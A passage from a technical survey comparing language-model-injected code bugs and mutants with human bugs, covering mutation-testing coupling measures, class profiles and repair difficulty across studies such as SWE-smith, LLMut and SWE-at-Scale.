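| SWE-smith, requested bugs | Three of nine kinds | One function or class | A sample rewrite | Those that fail an existing test |
| SWE-smith, reversed pull requests | None | The files in a past change, up to eight | The past change itself | Those that fail an existing test |
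| Meta's system | Privacy violations | Every method in one class | A past privacy bug | Those that compile and pass every existing test |
| Test-aware generation | Subtle logic bugs | A minimal change to one function | None | Those that pass the basic tests and fail a larger set |

The mix of classes among injected errors therefore reflects the model's instructions and the filters as well as the model itself. This matters most when the request supplies the classes. Granger and colleagues, for example, gave their models a taxonomy of five classes. If the resulting errors fit those classes, that shows that the models followed instructions, but it is not evidence that they make the same kinds of mistakes as people. The same applies to lists of familiar programming mistakes like SWE-smith's, because the person who wrote the list already knew what mistakes people make.

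The injection procedure can affect how much the variety of errors depends on the model. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hardware designs in which an algorithm picks a line and one of 16 types of error, and a model only writes the edit. The paper compares it with Firefly, an older system that lets the model choose both the place and the type. On the same processor design, BugGen 2.0 produced 14 types of error with each of three models, whereas Firefly produced 10, 12 and 15. Each run yielded 324 to 360 accepted faulty designs, so sample size is unlikely to explain the difference.

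Luu and colleagues also found that the proportions of the types stayed much the same when they changed the model, and concluded that the pipeline matters more for diversity than the model does. This is to be expected, because an algorithm chooses the type before the model writes anything. The algorithm cuts a type's weight by a quarter each time an edit of that type fails to compile, so after four failures the type is about a third as likely to come up again in the same part of the design. The final profile therefore favours types of error that are easy to write as code that compiles.

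Injected errors can still be useful for comparison. If two models receive the same request and their output passes through the same filter, any difference between their error profiles must come from the models or from chance. Properties that the request doesn't specify are also informative. For example, a prompt for an off-by-one error doesn't determine which tests will fail or whether a reviewer will notice the error. Naming the error type in the prompt is also reasonable when a tester needs a hundred errors of that type.

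### Asking for less

To learn what kinds of errors a model prefers, a researcher could supply a working function and ask for a version with one bug, without giving a list of bug types, a marked line or an example. The results would include many that most projects discard. Yang and colleagues had to forbid comments that pointed out the bug, because their model otherwise tended to add them. In Firefly, only 56 of one model's 140 attempts on an encryption circuit were usable, and 77 failed basic checks or didn't compile. But the same model succeeded in 339 of 340 attempts on the processor design, so the share of unusable attempts depends heavily on the code.

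Tip and colleagues measured how making a request less specific changes the mutants a model produces. Their full request produced 9,967 suggestions for 13 JavaScript packages. Of these, 29% had invalid syntax and about 4% were duplicates or identical to the original code, which left 6,712 mutants. Removing the sentence that suggested kinds of change reduced the number slightly, to 6,442. Asking for one alternative instead of three reduced it to 2,333, and those edits were smaller on average in every package. A minimal request, which asked only for code to fill the placeholder, produced 1,326 mutants.

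The minimal request produced larger edits in every package, and in most they were larger by more than half. Some edits replaced a simple value with a large block of code. The minimal request left out the purpose of the replacement, so these edits don't show which bugs a model would freely choose to inject, even though they might look strange beside human bugs.

These results suggest that a list of bug types has little effect on how many errors a model produces or how large they are. They don't show whether the list affects which types of error the model produces, because Tip and colleagues counted mutants and measured the length of edits but didn't sort the mutants by type.

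Even the full request produced many harmless edits. Of 517 model-written mutants that had survived the tests, Tip and colleagues judged 105 (20%) equivalent to the original, compared with 5 of 430 (1%) from a rule-based tool. Some of the model's equivalent mutants added an extra argument to a function call, which JavaScript ignores. Dropping these edits is reasonable when the aim is to improve tests, but a study of how models respond when asked for a bug should count them, because failing to introduce one is also a result.

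Such a study would also need to repeat its requests, but repetition adds little when the temperature, which controls randomness, is at its lowest setting. For one package, Tip and colleagues found that 97% of the distinct mutants from five runs at the lowest temperature appeared in every run. At a high temperature, only 17 of 4,200 did.

The most useful check would be to give one model several differently worded requests, classify the errors it injects for each, and measure how far apart the profiles are. In the earlier example with invented numbers, injected errors and human bugs were 0.15 apart. If two reasonable wordings produced profiles 0.20 apart, a researcher could not attribute that 0.15 to the model.

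## Testing injected errors against real bugs

Researchers can use tests to check whether an injected error behaves like a human bug, regardless of how the error was requested and filtered. They start with a bug that a programmer has already fixed and have a model inject errors into the fixed version. Then they run the same tests on the buggy program and on each injected version, and compare which tests fail. This method avoids disagreements between annotators because nobody has to classify the faults. The result depends on the tests, where the model puts the errors, and how much overlap counts as a match.

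### Comparing two sets of failing tests

The usual measure is the Ochiai coefficient from the first section. If B is the set of tests that fail on the bug and M is the set that fail on the mutant, then

Ochiai(B, M) = |B ∩ M| / √(|B| × |M|)

where |B ∩ M| is the number of tests that fail on both. Suppose the bug fails tests 1 and 2, and the mutant fails tests 1, 2, 5 and 7. They have two failing tests in common, so the coefficient is 2 / √(2 × 4) = 2 / √8, or about 0.71. The mutant reproduces the bug but breaks more.

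A mutant that fails only test 1 also scores 0.71 (1 / √(2 × 1)). The mutant that breaks too much can make a test suite look better than it is, because a suite that contains only test 5 kills that mutant but misses the bug. The mutant that breaks too little can make a suite look worse than it is, because a suite that contains only test 2 finds the bug but misses that mutant.

Researchers differ widely in how strictly they define a match. Ojdanic and colleagues say a mutant resembles a bug only if the coefficient is 1. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* uses the same rule for security flaws. Others require only that the mutant and the bug share at least one failing test.

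### 851 Java bugs

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares mutants generated by rules with mutants generated by language models. The January 2026 version covers 851 Java bugs and 701,400 mutants. Of the bugs, 605 come from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty entries to programming contests.

The rule-based tools were PIT and Major, with all their operators switched on. The researchers also ran µBERT, BugFarm and a Java version of LLMorpheus, and wrote their own prompt, LLMut. LLMut gives a model the whole method and six small bugs from another collection, and asks for one mutant per line of code. The prompt uses "mutant" in the mutation-testing sense, so the models were not simply told to write a bug.

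A bug counts as matched if the tests that expose it also kill at least one mutant. A mutant counts as coupled if it fails at least one of those tests. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Source of the mutants | Mutants | Bugs matched | Mutants coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 340,728 | 40.1% | 23.5% |
| Major | 20,831 | 66.9% | 38.9% |
| µBERT | 12,946 | 60.5% | 47.3% |
| BugFarm with DeepSeek-V3 | 13,896 | 58.9% | 48.0% |
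| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 21,356 | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91.1% | 50.8% |
| LLMut with StarChat | 28,058 | 38.5% | 34.0% |

The best combination of request and model matched 91.1% of the bugs. Major matched 66.9%, not far from the 73% that Just and colleagues found with the same tool. Major is a more demanding comparison than the average of about 42% that Wang and colleagues give for the rule-based tools. That average weights each tool by its number of mutants, and PIT made 94% of them.

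The choice of model mattered as much as the choice between models and rules. Given the same request, StarChat, a small open model from 2023, produced errors that matched fewer bugs than PIT's did. The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024, so current models may well do better.

The six example bugs in the request don't explain the results. On a smaller set of bugs, removing the examples changed the share matched from 85.0% to 84.7% with GPT-4o and from 85.5% to 85.8% with DeepSeek-V3.

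### More overlap, but few exact matches

A mutant counts toward the coupling rate if it fails at least one test that the bug also fails, however many other tests it breaks. Wang and colleagues also sorted the mutants by how their failing tests relate to the bug's. In the table below, the example column assumes a bug that fails tests 1 and 2, and both model columns are for DeepSeek-V3.

| Tests that the mutant fails | Example | Ochiai | PIT | Major | LLMorpheus | LLMut |
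|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the bug's tests | 1, 2 | 1 | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| All the bug's tests, and others | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 0.71 | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Some of the bug's tests, no others | 1 | 0.71 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Some of the bug's tests, and others | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 0.35 | 6.9% | 22.4% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Only other tests | 5, 7 | 0 | 30.6% | 13.2% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
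| None | – | – | 45.9% | 47.9% | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Rule-based tools produce mutants that fail exactly the bug's tests about as often as the best model-based methods do. With GPT-4o, the LLMut request produced them 6.8% of the time, less often than either rule-based tool. Most of the models' advantage in coupling comes from mutants that fail some of the bug's tests along with others, which account for 11 points of LLMorpheus's 13-percentage-point lead over Major.

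One reason is that about three quarters of the models' mutants fail at least one test, compared with just over half of the rule-made ones. Among mutants that fail at least one test, 75% of Major's are coupled, compared with 69% of LLMorpheus's and 68% of LLMut's. Among these, exact matches are also slightly more common for the rule-made mutants (18 to 19%) than for the model-made ones (15 to 16%).

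Another experiment also suggests that the coupling rate rises when mutants do more damage to the code. When Wang and colleagues asked for mutants that combined several changes, the rate rose from 38% to 51% with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The share of bugs matched stayed the same with GPT-4o and fell slightly with DeepSeek-V3. The combined mutants failed more of the bugs' tests, but there is no sign that they imitated more bugs.

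The models' close matches do seem to be spread over more bugs. LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 reached an Ochiai coefficient of 0.8 for 509 of the 851 bugs, compared with 302 for Major and 196 for PIT. The meaning of these counts is uncertain. By the researchers' definition, a bug counts only if its mutants average at least 0.8. But when a bug makes only one test fail, a mutant must match it exactly to score that high, because one extra failing test lowers the score to 0.71. Only 11% of the mutants are exact matches, so it is hard to see how 60% of the bugs could reach that average. The counts make more sense as the number of bugs with at least one close mutant.

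The study's column of average Ochiai coefficients appears to contain the share of closely matched bugs rather than an average. Its value for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 is 59.8%, which is 509 divided by 851, and the values for Major and PIT are also their counts divided by 851. The column therefore doesn't show that a typical model-made mutant scores 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also examined about 95 surviving mutants from each source, set aside the equivalent ones, and recorded why the tests had missed the rest. Among the survivors from PIT and Major, 46% were in code that no test ran, compared with 54% for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 and 63% for LLMut with GPT-4o. Only 24 to 31% of LLMorpheus's survivors were in code that no test ran, but more than half ran without changing the program's internal state.

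For each of these sources, between 17 and 27% of the surviving mutants produced a wrong state that no test reported. A wrong state can disappear before it reaches the output, or a weak oracle can miss it, and the study doesn't separate the two. The roughly 15 to 25 such mutants from each source are too few to show whether wrong states disappear more often in rule-made mutants than in model-made ones.

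### Where the mutants are

Every tool in this comparison mutated only the code within three lines of the bug. This is reasonable for comparing kinds of fault, because the faults then differ in what they do rather than in where they are. But it raises all the coupling rates, because the tests that expose the bug also run the code around it. A mutant that breaks anything there will probably break one of those tests.

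µBERT gives a rough idea of how much the location matters. Near the bugs, 70% of its mutants that failed any test were coupled. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants*, let µBERT mutate the whole of each file that a security fix had changed, and only 35% of the mutants that failed a test also failed one of the tests for the flaw. The two studies used different bugs, so location may not explain the whole gap.

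The restriction also takes away the main strength of rule-based tools, which is making huge numbers of mutants with little computation. Ojdanic and colleagues let PIT mutate every class that a fix had changed, which gave about 2,200 mutants per bug instead of the 400 in the other study. For 65% of the bugs, at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests as the bug. In the other study, where PIT was restricted to code near the bug, it matched only 40%, even though a match did not require identical failures. The two studies share only some of their bugs, but the restriction seems to explain much of PIT's low score.

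In a later study, *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, largely the same researchers used the LLMut request to mutate whole methods. GPT-4o's mutants now matched only 30% of 701 Defects4J bugs and 7% of 1,290 contest bugs, but GPT-4o returned only 14% and 6% of the mutants it was asked for. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, returned 51% and 76% of the requested mutants and matched 78% and 81% of the bugs. So a model that follows the instructions can match most bugs without knowing which lines they were on. The researchers used no rule-based tools in this study and describe the measure slightly differently, so these results don't show whether models keep their lead over Major when both mutate whole methods.

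### How many mutants there are

A tool that makes more mutants has more chances to match a bug, and LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 made 60% more than Major. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues drew random samples of 11,397 mutants from each source and repeated the comparison ten times. On average, LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 matched 89.2% of the bugs, Major 68.8% and PIT 31.6%, so the number of mutants doesn't explain the models' lead.

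Major's figures are inconsistent, though. Its share of bugs matched rose from 66.9% with all its mutants to 68.8% with a random sample of them, which is impossible if the sample came from the same set. Its coupling rate also rose, from 38.9% to 45.4%, which is far too much to be due to chance in a sample of this size. The two sets of results must come from somewhat different data. If the higher coupling rate is correct, LLMorpheus leads Major by 6 percentage points instead of 13.

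Under the stricter definition, the result was different when Ojdanic and colleagues compared tools on the same number of mutants. µBERT found exact matches for about as many bugs as PIT did. iBiR, which reverses fix patterns instead of using a language model, did best. µBERT's model is small and old, so these results are little evidence of how GPT-4o would have done.

A tool can also inject one fault that matches a real bug even if most of its faults are unlike that bug. *IBIR* (2020) reports that when iBiR injected 100 faults for each bug, the best fault had an Ochiai coefficient above 0.5 for more than half of the bugs, but many of the others scored low.

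### Bugs the models may have seen

The Defects4J bugs are between 7 and 20 years old, and their code, fixes and tests have been public for most of that time. A model could have memorised some of them and reproduced a bug from memory when asked for a mutant. The contest bugs date from March to June 2024. GPT-4o's training data end before October 2023, so it cannot have seen them, but DeepSeek-V3 may have. The per-project counts in Wang and colleagues allow a comparison of the two collections:

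| Source of the mutants | Matched, 605 Defects4J bugs | Matched, 246 contest bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | 36% | 49% |
| Major | 71% | 56% |
| BugFarm with DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 48% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 52% |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 92% | 85% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 79% |

On the newer contest bugs, only the LLMut request still beats Major. LLMorpheus and BugFarm, which beat or come close to Major on Defects4J, both match fewer contest bugs than Major. This drop alone is not evidence of memorisation, because Major also dropped, by 15 percentage points, and it cannot memorise bugs. Contest entries are short programs that each solve a single puzzle, and their bugs may be harder to match with edits near the right line.

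GPT-4o matched 208 of the 246 contest bugs, compared with 138 for Major, so its lead doesn't depend on the bugs being in its training data.

The researchers also counted how often each tool produced exactly the same text as the human bug. On Defects4J, GPT-4o did so 63 times and Major 22 times. On the contest bugs, GPT-4o did so 25 times and Major 92 times, more than any other tool. Many contest bugs are presumably slips that a mutation operator can reproduce. GPT-4o produced about one copy for every ten bugs in both collections, as one would expect if memorisation had little effect. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, the rate fell from 23 copies per hundred bugs on Defects4J to 13 on the contest bugs, while Major's rose about tenfold. GPT-4o mini could have memorised some Defects4J bugs, though it still matched 83% of the contest bugs.

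### The size and range of the edits

Model-made mutants clearly differ from rule-made ones in form. Wang and colleagues measured this using syntax trees, which represent a program as nested parts. For example, a loop might contain a condition, which contains a comparison, which contains two variables. Each part is a node with a type, such as a method call or a fixed value.

LLMut's mutants, generated with DeepSeek-V3, introduced 49 types of node that were not in the original code, compared with 31 to 33 for BugFarm's and 2 for Major's. The six example bugs in the LLMut request introduced only one new type, so the variety in the models' mutants did not come from the examples.

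A count of types gives a rare edit as much weight as a common one, and most of the edits were of a few types. For LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, 44% of the new nodes were fixed values, as when `true` replaces a comparison. Another 16% were operations on two values, such as additions or comparisons, and 9% created a new object. A tool with around ten fixed rules can also be expected to introduce few types. Comparing tools leaves open the more interesting question of whether human bugs have the same range.

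The models use many more kinds of edit than Major does, but most of their edits are small. The distance between a mutant and the original is the number of syntax-tree nodes that have to be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one into the other. Replacing `<=` with `<` changes one node, while wrapping `values` in `set()` adds at least two, one for the call and one for the function's name. About 90% of the mutants from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 were within two edits of the original (46% at one edit and 44% at two), compared with 97% of Major's (69% and 28%). The prompt encourages small edits by asking for mutants, which are small by convention.

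The models rarely delete code. Only 3.8% of the mutants from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 removed the code that was supposed to be changed, and no model exceeded 6% with any request. Major deleted code in 15% of its mutants, and in others it often replaced a statement with an empty one. Omissions are much more common among human bugs, and made up 64% of the faults in Durães and Madeira's field study.

LLMorpheus produces few deletions because it has to fill a placeholder, but LLMut puts no limits on the type of edit. Injected errors may therefore really include a smaller proportion of deletions than human bugs do. The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because replacing a condition with `true` removes a check without deleting anything. A model might also delete more if it were asked to imitate a forgotten step instead of to produce a mutant.

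### Looking like a bug and behaving like one

Wang and colleagues suggest that the variety of the models' edits may explain why their mutants are more often coupled to real bugs. Ojdanic and colleagues give a reason to doubt this explanation in a study that tested whether faults that look more like a real bug also behave more like it. They used 592 Defects4J bugs and mutants from PIT, iBiR, µBERT and DeepMutation. DeepMutation was trained on about 787,000 bug fixes.

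They measured textual similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, and behavioural similarity with the Ochiai coefficient. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.1. The mutants whose text was closest to the bug had an average Ochiai coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the most distant and 0.41 for mutants picked at random.

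They also divided each bug's mutants into four equal groups by how closely their text resembled the bug. For 55% of the bugs, at least one mutant in the least similar group failed exactly the same tests as the bug, compared with 58% for the most similar group.

One of their examples works like the leap-year bug described earlier. The human bug leaves out a check for a missing value, and a mutant generated by a rule replaces that check's condition with `true`. The BLEU score between the two is only 0.48, but both versions crash on the same inputs.

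The result is less general than the correlation suggests, because it applies only to small edits in the same class that overlap with the bug in behaviour. Within that group, a more human-looking edit is no more likely to behave like the human bug. A mutant changes a few tokens in a long class, so nearly all of its text matches the bug's. BLEU scores averaged about 0.95 both for the mutants that behaved most like the bug and for those that behaved least like it, which leaves little variation in text to measure. The researchers also left out mutants identical to the bug, which necessarily behave the same way, and mutants that shared no failing tests with it.

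DeepMutation learned its edits from human fixes, but this did not make the effects of its mutants more like those of human bugs. It found exact matches for only 10% of the real bugs. It made about a tenth as many mutants per bug as PIT, which accounts for some of the gap. But its mutants were also easier to kill, each failing about ten more tests on average than the other tools' mutants.

### The same tests, failing for different reasons

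An injected error and a real bug may differ even if they make exactly the same tests fail. A test can fail because the program returned a wrong number, crashed or never finished, and the comparison counts all of these as the same failure.

Garg and colleagues studied 45 vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with at least one test that fails when the flaw is present. µBERT produced 7,725 mutants that failed at least one test, and they checked whether each mutant failed the same tests as the vulnerability, with the same error.

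| How the mutant compares with the vulnerability | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same tests, same reasons | 90 | 1.2% |
| Same tests, same reasons, and other tests fail too | 288 | 3.7% |
| Same tests, at least one different reason | 556 | 7.2% |
| Same tests, at least one different reason, and other tests fail too | 1,341 | 17.4% |
| Only some of the vulnerability's tests | 431 | 5.6% |
| None of the vulnerability's tests | 5,019 | 65.0% |

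The 646 mutants that failed exactly the vulnerability's tests would each have an Ochiai coefficient of 1, but only 90 of them (14%) failed those tests for the same reasons as the vulnerability. The number of exact matches in Wang and colleagues may be similarly inflated, for both rule-made and model-made mutants. The proportion could be quite different in their study, because many of the vulnerabilities behind the 14% figure have only one test, and almost any serious breakage will make a single test fail.

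The results look much better when counted by vulnerability. For 32 of the 45, at least one mutant failed all the tests that the vulnerable code failed, and for the same reasons, though for 11 of these every such mutant also failed other tests. For another 7, some mutants failed the same tests but for different reasons. No mutant matched the remaining 6 in either way.

In one of these vulnerabilities, an image reader kept asking for more data after the file had ended. At the end of a file, the read operation returns −1, and the program didn't treat that value as an error, so it looped forever. An attacker could use such a file to hang a server. The fix and one of µBERT's mutants differ in a single operator:

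```java
if (n < 0)  { throw new ImageReadException(...); }   // fixed
if (n == 0) { throw new ImageReadException(...); }   // mutant
```

In the mutant, −1 no longer raises the error, so the endless loop returns and the test fails for the same reason as before the fix. The two faulty programs still differ when the file contains a zero at that point, because the mutant raises an error while the vulnerable version reads on. Apparently, no test in the suite exposed this difference. Failing the same tests for the same reasons shows only that two faults are alike on the tested inputs.

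Faults that match on every available test may still differ in how hard they are to repair. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) asked 14 language models to repair 15 of the real vulnerabilities and 41 mutants that reproduced their failures, including the error messages. They gave the models each faulty function but not the tests. The models repaired the real vulnerabilities more often than the mutants.

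This could mean that the artificial flaws are harder to spot. In the image reader, the real vulnerability is a missing check, while the artificial flaw is a plausible-looking check for the wrong value. But the models may also have seen the real vulnerabilities and their published fixes during training. In addition, 28 of the 41 artificial flaws imitate just four of the vulnerabilities. If those four are hard to repair, the artificial flaws will look harder as a group even if each one is exactly as hard to repair as the vulnerability it imitates.

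## Comparing class profiles: errors made on request, by accident and by people

An injected error can fail the same tests as a human bug even if the collection it comes from has a very different mix of mistakes from a collection of human bugs. Class profiles can reveal that difference. They are most useful when the same model made some of the errors on request and others by accident, because they can then show whether asking for a bug changes the kinds of errors the model makes.

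### Two ways to break the same projects

Sonwane and colleagues had an agent either break a project on purpose or add a feature to it, using the same 128 Python projects as SWE-smith. They call the deliberate bugs BugInstruct and the accidental ones FeatAdd. For FeatAdd, the agent was told to think of a feature itself and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test failed anyway, the researchers counted the change as an accidental bug. Otherwise, the agent kept changing the code until one failed. A language model then wrote a bug report for each case from the output of the failed tests.

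They compared these bugs with SWE-smith's and with two human collections: SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real issues, and R2E-Gym, which undoes past changes to Python projects. As with SWE-smith's reversed pull requests, the older code this restores was not necessarily buggy.

A language model also did the classifying. It summarised bugs from all the collections together, grouped the summaries and summarised them again until ten classes remained:

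- a changed or incompatible public interface
- wrong logic or a wrong condition
- mishandled inputs, boundaries or special values
- wrong arguments passed on, often to a parent class
- a missing import or name
- stale or wrongly shared state
- wrong copying, or unexpected changes to a caller's data
- violation of an outside standard
- mishandled files or other resources
- leaked passwords or other sensitive data

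FeatAdd's bugs were the most evenly spread over these classes, and Sonwane and colleagues found its profile similar to those of the two human collections. SWE-smith's bugs leaned towards wrong logic. Most BugInstruct bugs fell into just two classes, shared state and copying. A short function shows what such bugs look like:

```python
def add_tag(tag, tags=[]):
    tags.append(tag)
    return tags
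```

Python creates the default list once and reuses it, so calling `add_tag("red")` and then `add_tag("blue")` returns both tags the second time. People make this mistake too, so BugInstruct differs from the human collections in the proportions of its classes rather than by containing a new one. The example fits both classes, because the calls share state and the function should have made a new list.

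The labels are uncertain for other reasons too. The model labelled each bug from a description and a patch, but people wrote the descriptions only for SWE-bench Verified. In FeatAdd, the model had to find the bug in a patch that also added a new feature. Sonwane and colleagues report no check against human labels and no measure of distance between the profiles, so the judgment that the profiles are "similar" rests on comparing charts by eye.

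Human bugs are also not spread evenly across classes. *SWE-at-Scale* balanced its sample of real fixes, but logic and interface bugs were still the largest classes. A collection with 10% of its bugs in each class would be unlike human bugs because it would be more varied.

The human profile depends on which bugs someone noticed and fixed. *PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs that coding agents found and bugs that maintainers had fixed into 33 types. The agents more often reported local faults, such as wrong comparisons, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of inputs and errors in a project's public interface. Some of the agents' reports may have been false alarms, but a collection of fixes probably contains too few of the small logic faults that users never notice. A set of injected errors with many wrong comparisons could therefore look less like human bugs than it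 is.

### What the requests asked for

The five techniques suggested in the BugInstruct request all involve shared data or data that changes unexpectedly. They include letting global variables affect later calls, sharing a list between recursive calls, and using one object in several operations without copying it. The requested bug must also be impossible to find reliably by reading the code, which favours faults whose effects appear far from their cause.

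The instruction alone may therefore explain why the errors concentrate in two classes, just as SWE-smith's list of bug types can shape its errors. The concentration is not evidence that a model tends to write such bugs when asked only to break a program.

The FeatAdd request doesn't mention bugs, but it is for a complex edit with at least two related changes in different files, so the two requests differ in more than intent. A cleaner experiment would have the agent add the same feature twice, once in good faith and once with a deliberately hidden bug.

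### Similar in class, different in size

| | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs compared | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 785 |
| Average patch, in tokens | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines changed | 5.6 | 36.0 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |

Of the three synthetic collections, FeatAdd is the closest to human bugs by class but the furthest by size, with patches eleven times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. BugInstruct's patches are only a tenth longer than the human ones, but its distribution of classes is skewed. Whether the accidental errors are more like human bugs than the requested ones therefore depends on whether "kind" means the class of the mistake or the form of the edit.

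The size figures exaggerate the difference, however. About half of the lines in a FeatAdd patch are documentation, and about half of the files it touches are new. That still leaves an average of 207 lines of code, compared with 15 for BugInstruct, but most of those lines presumably work. A FeatAdd patch is also the whole change that introduced a bug, while a SWE-bench Verified patch is only the fix. The human change that introduced the SWE-bench bug may have been just as long. It would be fairer to compare the size of the smallest repair that makes the tests pass and keeps the new feature, but Sonwane and colleagues don't report it.

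### Failing tests without a bug

Some of the FeatAdd examples may not be bugs. For example, Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses, has a test that compares its list of data sources with a fixed list. The agent added a source for technology terms, and the test failed. The sensible fix is to update the test, unless the new source was unwanted.

Another example comes from Pygments, which colours source code for display. A test failed because one style's colour contrast had improved beyond a stored value, and the message contained congratulations and the name of a script for updating the stored values. Sonwane and colleagues present this as a copying bug, although its description doesn't mention copying. Either the patch contained some other problem or the classifier made a mistake.

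In both examples, the code may be correct and the oracle may be out of date. Human developers cause such failures too, but they usually update the test along with the code, so the failures don't end up in collections of bugs. An outdated oracle can also make a collection look harder than it is. Before Mahmud audited the oracles for the circuit designs, most reviewers seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. Mahmud found that this apparent blind spot was largely due to faulty oracles.

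### Harder than human bugs

Sonwane and colleagues also measured how often three models could repair the bugs, using the same tools each time:

| Repairing model | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

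FeatAdd was the hardest collection for the two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and BugInstruct was the hardest for GPT-4o. Difficulty is useful in a training exercise or a benchmark, but it isn't a sign of realism. For Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-smith's bugs were almost exactly as hard as those in SWE-bench Verified, and FeatAdd's were much harder. Judged by difficulty alone, FeatAdd would be the least human-like of the three synthetic collections for both of the stronger models.

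Selection explains some of this. Engineers checked that the description of each SWE-bench Verified issue contained enough information to solve it. Sonwane and colleagues describe no such check for FeatAdd, and some of its bug reports are vague. One contains only a complaint that code examples in the documentation fail with import errors, and a program that "should work fine normally".

The gap is larger for newer models. In *SWE-at-Scale*, four models from 2026 solved 70 to 97% of SWE-bench Verified but 38 to 62% of a new set of FeatAdd bugs. The reported rates on the new set are all multiples of 1/29, so the set was small. SWE-bench Verified has been public for years, so newer models may have seen its fixes during training, and its solve rates are becoming a poor measure of how hard human bugs are.

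### Requested and accidental errors in the same functions

*SWE-at-Scale* compares deliberate and accidental errors in a more controlled way. It uses two SWE-smith methods, which ask a model either to add a bug or to rewrite code without seeing the original. For each SWE-bench Verified task, the researchers applied both methods to the corrected versions of the functions that the human fix had changed, and kept the results that made a test fail. The same three models produced both sets of errors in the same functions, although rewriting still gave them more code to get wrong.

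The accidental errors were generally harder to repair. Four models attempted both sets from each of the three bug-writing models, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons they repaired fewer of the accidental errors. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 75% of the bugs that GPT-5.4-mini made on request and 61% of those it made by accident while rewriting.

The accidental errors also seemed more natural to people. Three software engineers compared a synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they would be more likely to see at work. Under the best rewriting setup, the majority chose the synthetic bug in 51.8% of cases, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. They chose the requested bugs much less often. They also often chose FeatAdd's bugs.

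The engineers preferred bugs from a model trained on reversed human fixes to real bugs in 55.9% of cases, and bugs from an enhanced version of the model in 61.2%. A synthetic bug can't be more real than a real one, so these choices measure how typical a bug seems, which is not quite the same as whether people make it. Many real bugs are odd, and a model that has learned common patterns may produce bugs closer to what engineers expect.

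Wu and colleagues had a language model rate the realism of their requested bugs without a real bug for comparison. It gave nearly half of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. The highly rated bugs were typically questionable modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, while their examples of the lowest-rated bugs looked like open sabotage. One request can therefore produce both kinds, which an average rating hides.

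Requested errors may also be repetitive. *SWE-at-Scale* had DeepSeek-V4-Flash plant bugs in the same file 200 times, and only 62% of the usable edits were distinct. On average, the bugs in a file were as varied as if they had been split evenly among about 2.3 types. For the model trained on human fixes, the figures were 88% and about 4.2 types. Requesting many errors from a few files will therefore probably produce many near-copies. There is no human figure for comparison, since nobody makes 200 separate mistakes in one file.

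### Students' mistakes

Programming courses offer a human baseline in which many people attempt the same task. In *Synthetic Students* (2024), MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put bugs into five Java programs. They sorted the results using a list of 18 mistakes that Altadmri and Brown had counted in 37 million compilations of student code. When GPT-4 had no guidance, 68.8% of its errors matched nothing on the list.

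This mostly reflects how Altadmri and Brown collected the mistakes, rather than a difference in kind. Their list consists largely of mistakes that stop a program from compiling, such as mismatched parentheses. More than half of GPT-4's unlisted errors were logic errors or off-by-one errors, in which a loop starts or stops one step too early or too late. Students make plenty of those too, but the programs still compile. A few of GPT-4's errors did look unlike a student's, such as an `if` with nothing between its parentheses.

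MacNeil and colleagues then told GPT-4 how common each mistake was among students, and found no significant difference between the resulting profile and the students'. Their test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of only three categories of error, presumably syntax, type and other. Individual mistakes still differed in frequency, with mismatched parentheses making up 33% of the students' mistakes and 18% of the model's, and stray semicolons 2% of the students' and 8% of the model's.

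A second experiment used a better-matched baseline, in which 900 students had written C programs that step through an array. This time every request asked for off-by-one errors:

| Error | Students | No further guidance | Four types named | Types and frequencies given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| Misses the first element | 20.9% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Misses the last element | 7.5% | 0% | 21% | 19% |
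| Reads before the start | 6.9% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Combinations, other errors and refusals | 0% | 48% | 17% | 9% |

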